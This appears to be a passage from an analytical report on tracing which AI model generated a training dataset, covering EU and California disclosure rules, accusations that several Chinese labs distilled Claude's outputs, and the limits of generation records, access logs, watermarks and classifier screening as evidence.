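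This doesn't show that the rules are equally good. With only five runs for each of the two main rules, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.5 points per round, and less chance of detecting a smaller one. The current model also wrote every text, so the experiment didn't test the source rule on choices between human and machine writing or between two models' writing.

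Knowing the source may still matter for a contract or a legal duty, but the experiment provides no evidence that it helps select better training data.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Regulators have begun to require some information about synthetic training data. In the EU, providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, using a template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). A provider must state whether it created synthetic data to train the model, or had someone else create it, and must name any models on the market that generated the data. One reason the Commission gives is that companies may want to know whether someone has used their models for distillation.

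The summary can still leave out much of what an auditor wants to know. A provider that downloads a public dataset of chatbot answers lists it with its other public datasets and doesn't have to name the model that wrote the answers. Providers also don't have to report the exact mix of their data, so the summary won't show what share came from X.

The EU's AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the summary template correctly, but it won't check whether the provider used specific content. An outsider who finds strong signs of model X's writing in another model, but no mention of X in that model's summary, would have a reason to ask the provider about it. The office was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish their summaries. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15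 million, whichever is higher.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to say whether they use synthetic data, but not which model generated it or how much of it there is. Its current text is available in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*.

### Accusations of distillation

AI companies also want to know who trains on their models' text. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting Claude's answers to improve their own models. It said they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

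Anthropic identified the companies from IP addresses, account details attached to requests, and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same activity on their own services. Anthropic doesn't cite the writing style of the accused companies' models as evidence. Its "behavioral fingerprinting" looks for suspicious patterns in requests, such as thousands of near-identical prompts from coordinated accounts. Rawat and colleagues say that Google's and OpenAI's defences against distillation also use information about requests.

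Such logs can show who collected a model's answers, but not what they did with them. Anthropic says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and that the campaign's timing matched MiniMax's public product plans. This supports the accusation, but outsiders would need the underlying records to check it. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published.

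In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named the same three developers as well as Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI (also called Zhipu). The agencies also said that Moonshot had used large amounts of Claude Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3.

Some studies of output support these accusations. Ko and colleagues and Desai and colleagues both found that recent Kimi and GLM models write like Claude. Output and access logs are different kinds of evidence, so their agreement makes it more likely that some of these companies trained on Claude's text.

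In the advisory, however, the NSA, CISA and FBI list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, so either the dates or the list must be wrong.

The US government has so far responded mostly with advice and proposals. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October it had not put any developer on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, for distillation. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported that month on a bill that would have NIST, the US standards agency, write guidance on distillation. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American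 AI Model Theft Act.

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report calling for penalties for "illicit extraction". The committees also want companies to know which models they are running. Their chairmen point out that anyone can download, adapt and rename an open model, which makes its origin hard to trace. If the US imposes sanctions, a mistaken attribution could seriously harm the accused company.

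### Records, logs and watermarks

The most direct way to find out which model wrote a dataset is to consult a record that the producer kept at the time. *Generation Provenance Before Behavior Attribution* (Chang and Zhu, 2026) recommends recording the prompt, temperature, software and exact model version for each item. The record should also show whether the item passed any filters and which training runs used it. A hash, a short code computed from the item's content, lets an auditor check that nobody has changed the item since.

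Incomplete records can prevent exact attribution. Chang and Zhu examined 113 synthetic recordings from a project on handovers between Japanese care workers. They could link every recording to its transcript and other files, but they couldn't identify the exact models used to make it, because the project had stored general model names, which can refer to different versions over time, and hadn't recorded which speech software produced each clip.

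They also point out that two different sources can produce the same item, and if the source wasn't recorded, no analysis of that item can identify it. Output biases can show that one source is more likely, especially across a large dataset, but they can't replace the missing record for a particular item.

Each kind of evidence has its own weakness:

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Main weakness |
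|---|---|---|---|
| Output biases | Anyone with the text and suitable reference text | The text resembles X's | Other models may resemble X, and rewriting can hide the source |
| Generation records | The dataset's producer | Which model and prompt produced each item | The producer may leave out or falsify entries |
| Access logs | The company running X | Which accounts received X's answers | They don't show who trained on the answers |
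| Watermarks | Whoever can check for the mark, usually X's provider | The text came from a model that adds the mark | The provider must add the mark in advance, and rewriting can remove it |

Access logs also may not identify the real customer. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that some resellers automatically hide information about their users. A developer can also buy other people's conversations with a chatbot without contacting its provider. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop.

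Watermarks are less reliable for auditing a trained model than for auditing a dataset. Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that further training can often weaken or remove a watermark that a student model acquired from its teacher.

An auditor can use output biases to check other evidence, such as the producer's records. If the records name a model, the auditor can rerun some of the prompts on it and compare the new answers with those in the dataset. This is much easier than searching for an unknown source, because the records supply the model's name, the prompts and the settings, but the same version of the model must still be available. If the answers clearly differ, the auditor can ask for an explanation before deciding whether the records are false.

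### Screening datasets and models

Screening with output biases takes few resources and doesn't need the producer's cooperation. An auditor with hundreds of datasets could use a classifier to choose which ones to investigate first. The same approach could pick out suspicious passages within a large dataset, or identify models whose training summaries deserve closer attention. A false alarm at this stage might lead only to an unnecessary request for records.

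Screening is easiest to justify when the text is unaltered and the auditor has good reference text from all the likely sources. A negative result is weaker evidence than a positive one. Companies with something to hide have the most reason to disguise the source, so screening may mainly catch careless or honest ones.

A match alone isn't enough to support an accusation, because similar output can have an innocent explanation. Suppose a company legally buys a dataset written by Kimi K3, and an auditor's classifier attributes 89% of the texts to Claude, much as Desai and colleagues' best judges did. If the auditor assumes a hit rate of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a Claude share of about 90%, even though Claude wrote none of the texts.

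Adding Kimi K3 to the classifier's training data might fix that case, but the auditor has to know that it is a possible source. The problem is worse when two models have the same ancestor, such as a base model or a teacher. Each may resemble the other even though neither developer used the other's text. Rawat and colleagues say the ancestry of modern models is so entangled that even researchers are often unsure which model was the true teacher.

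A company might also have used X's text with permission, since some licences allow distillation. Output biases can't show whether the company broke a rule, because that depends on what it agreed to and how it got the text.

Before accusing a company, an auditor should test the match against models closely related to X, models known to have been trained on X's outputs, and unrelated models. The auditor should also measure error rates on rewritten text and consider how common undisclosed use of X's outputs is, since most flags will be false if it's rare. If the match still holds, generation records, purchase contracts or access logs could show whether the company used them.
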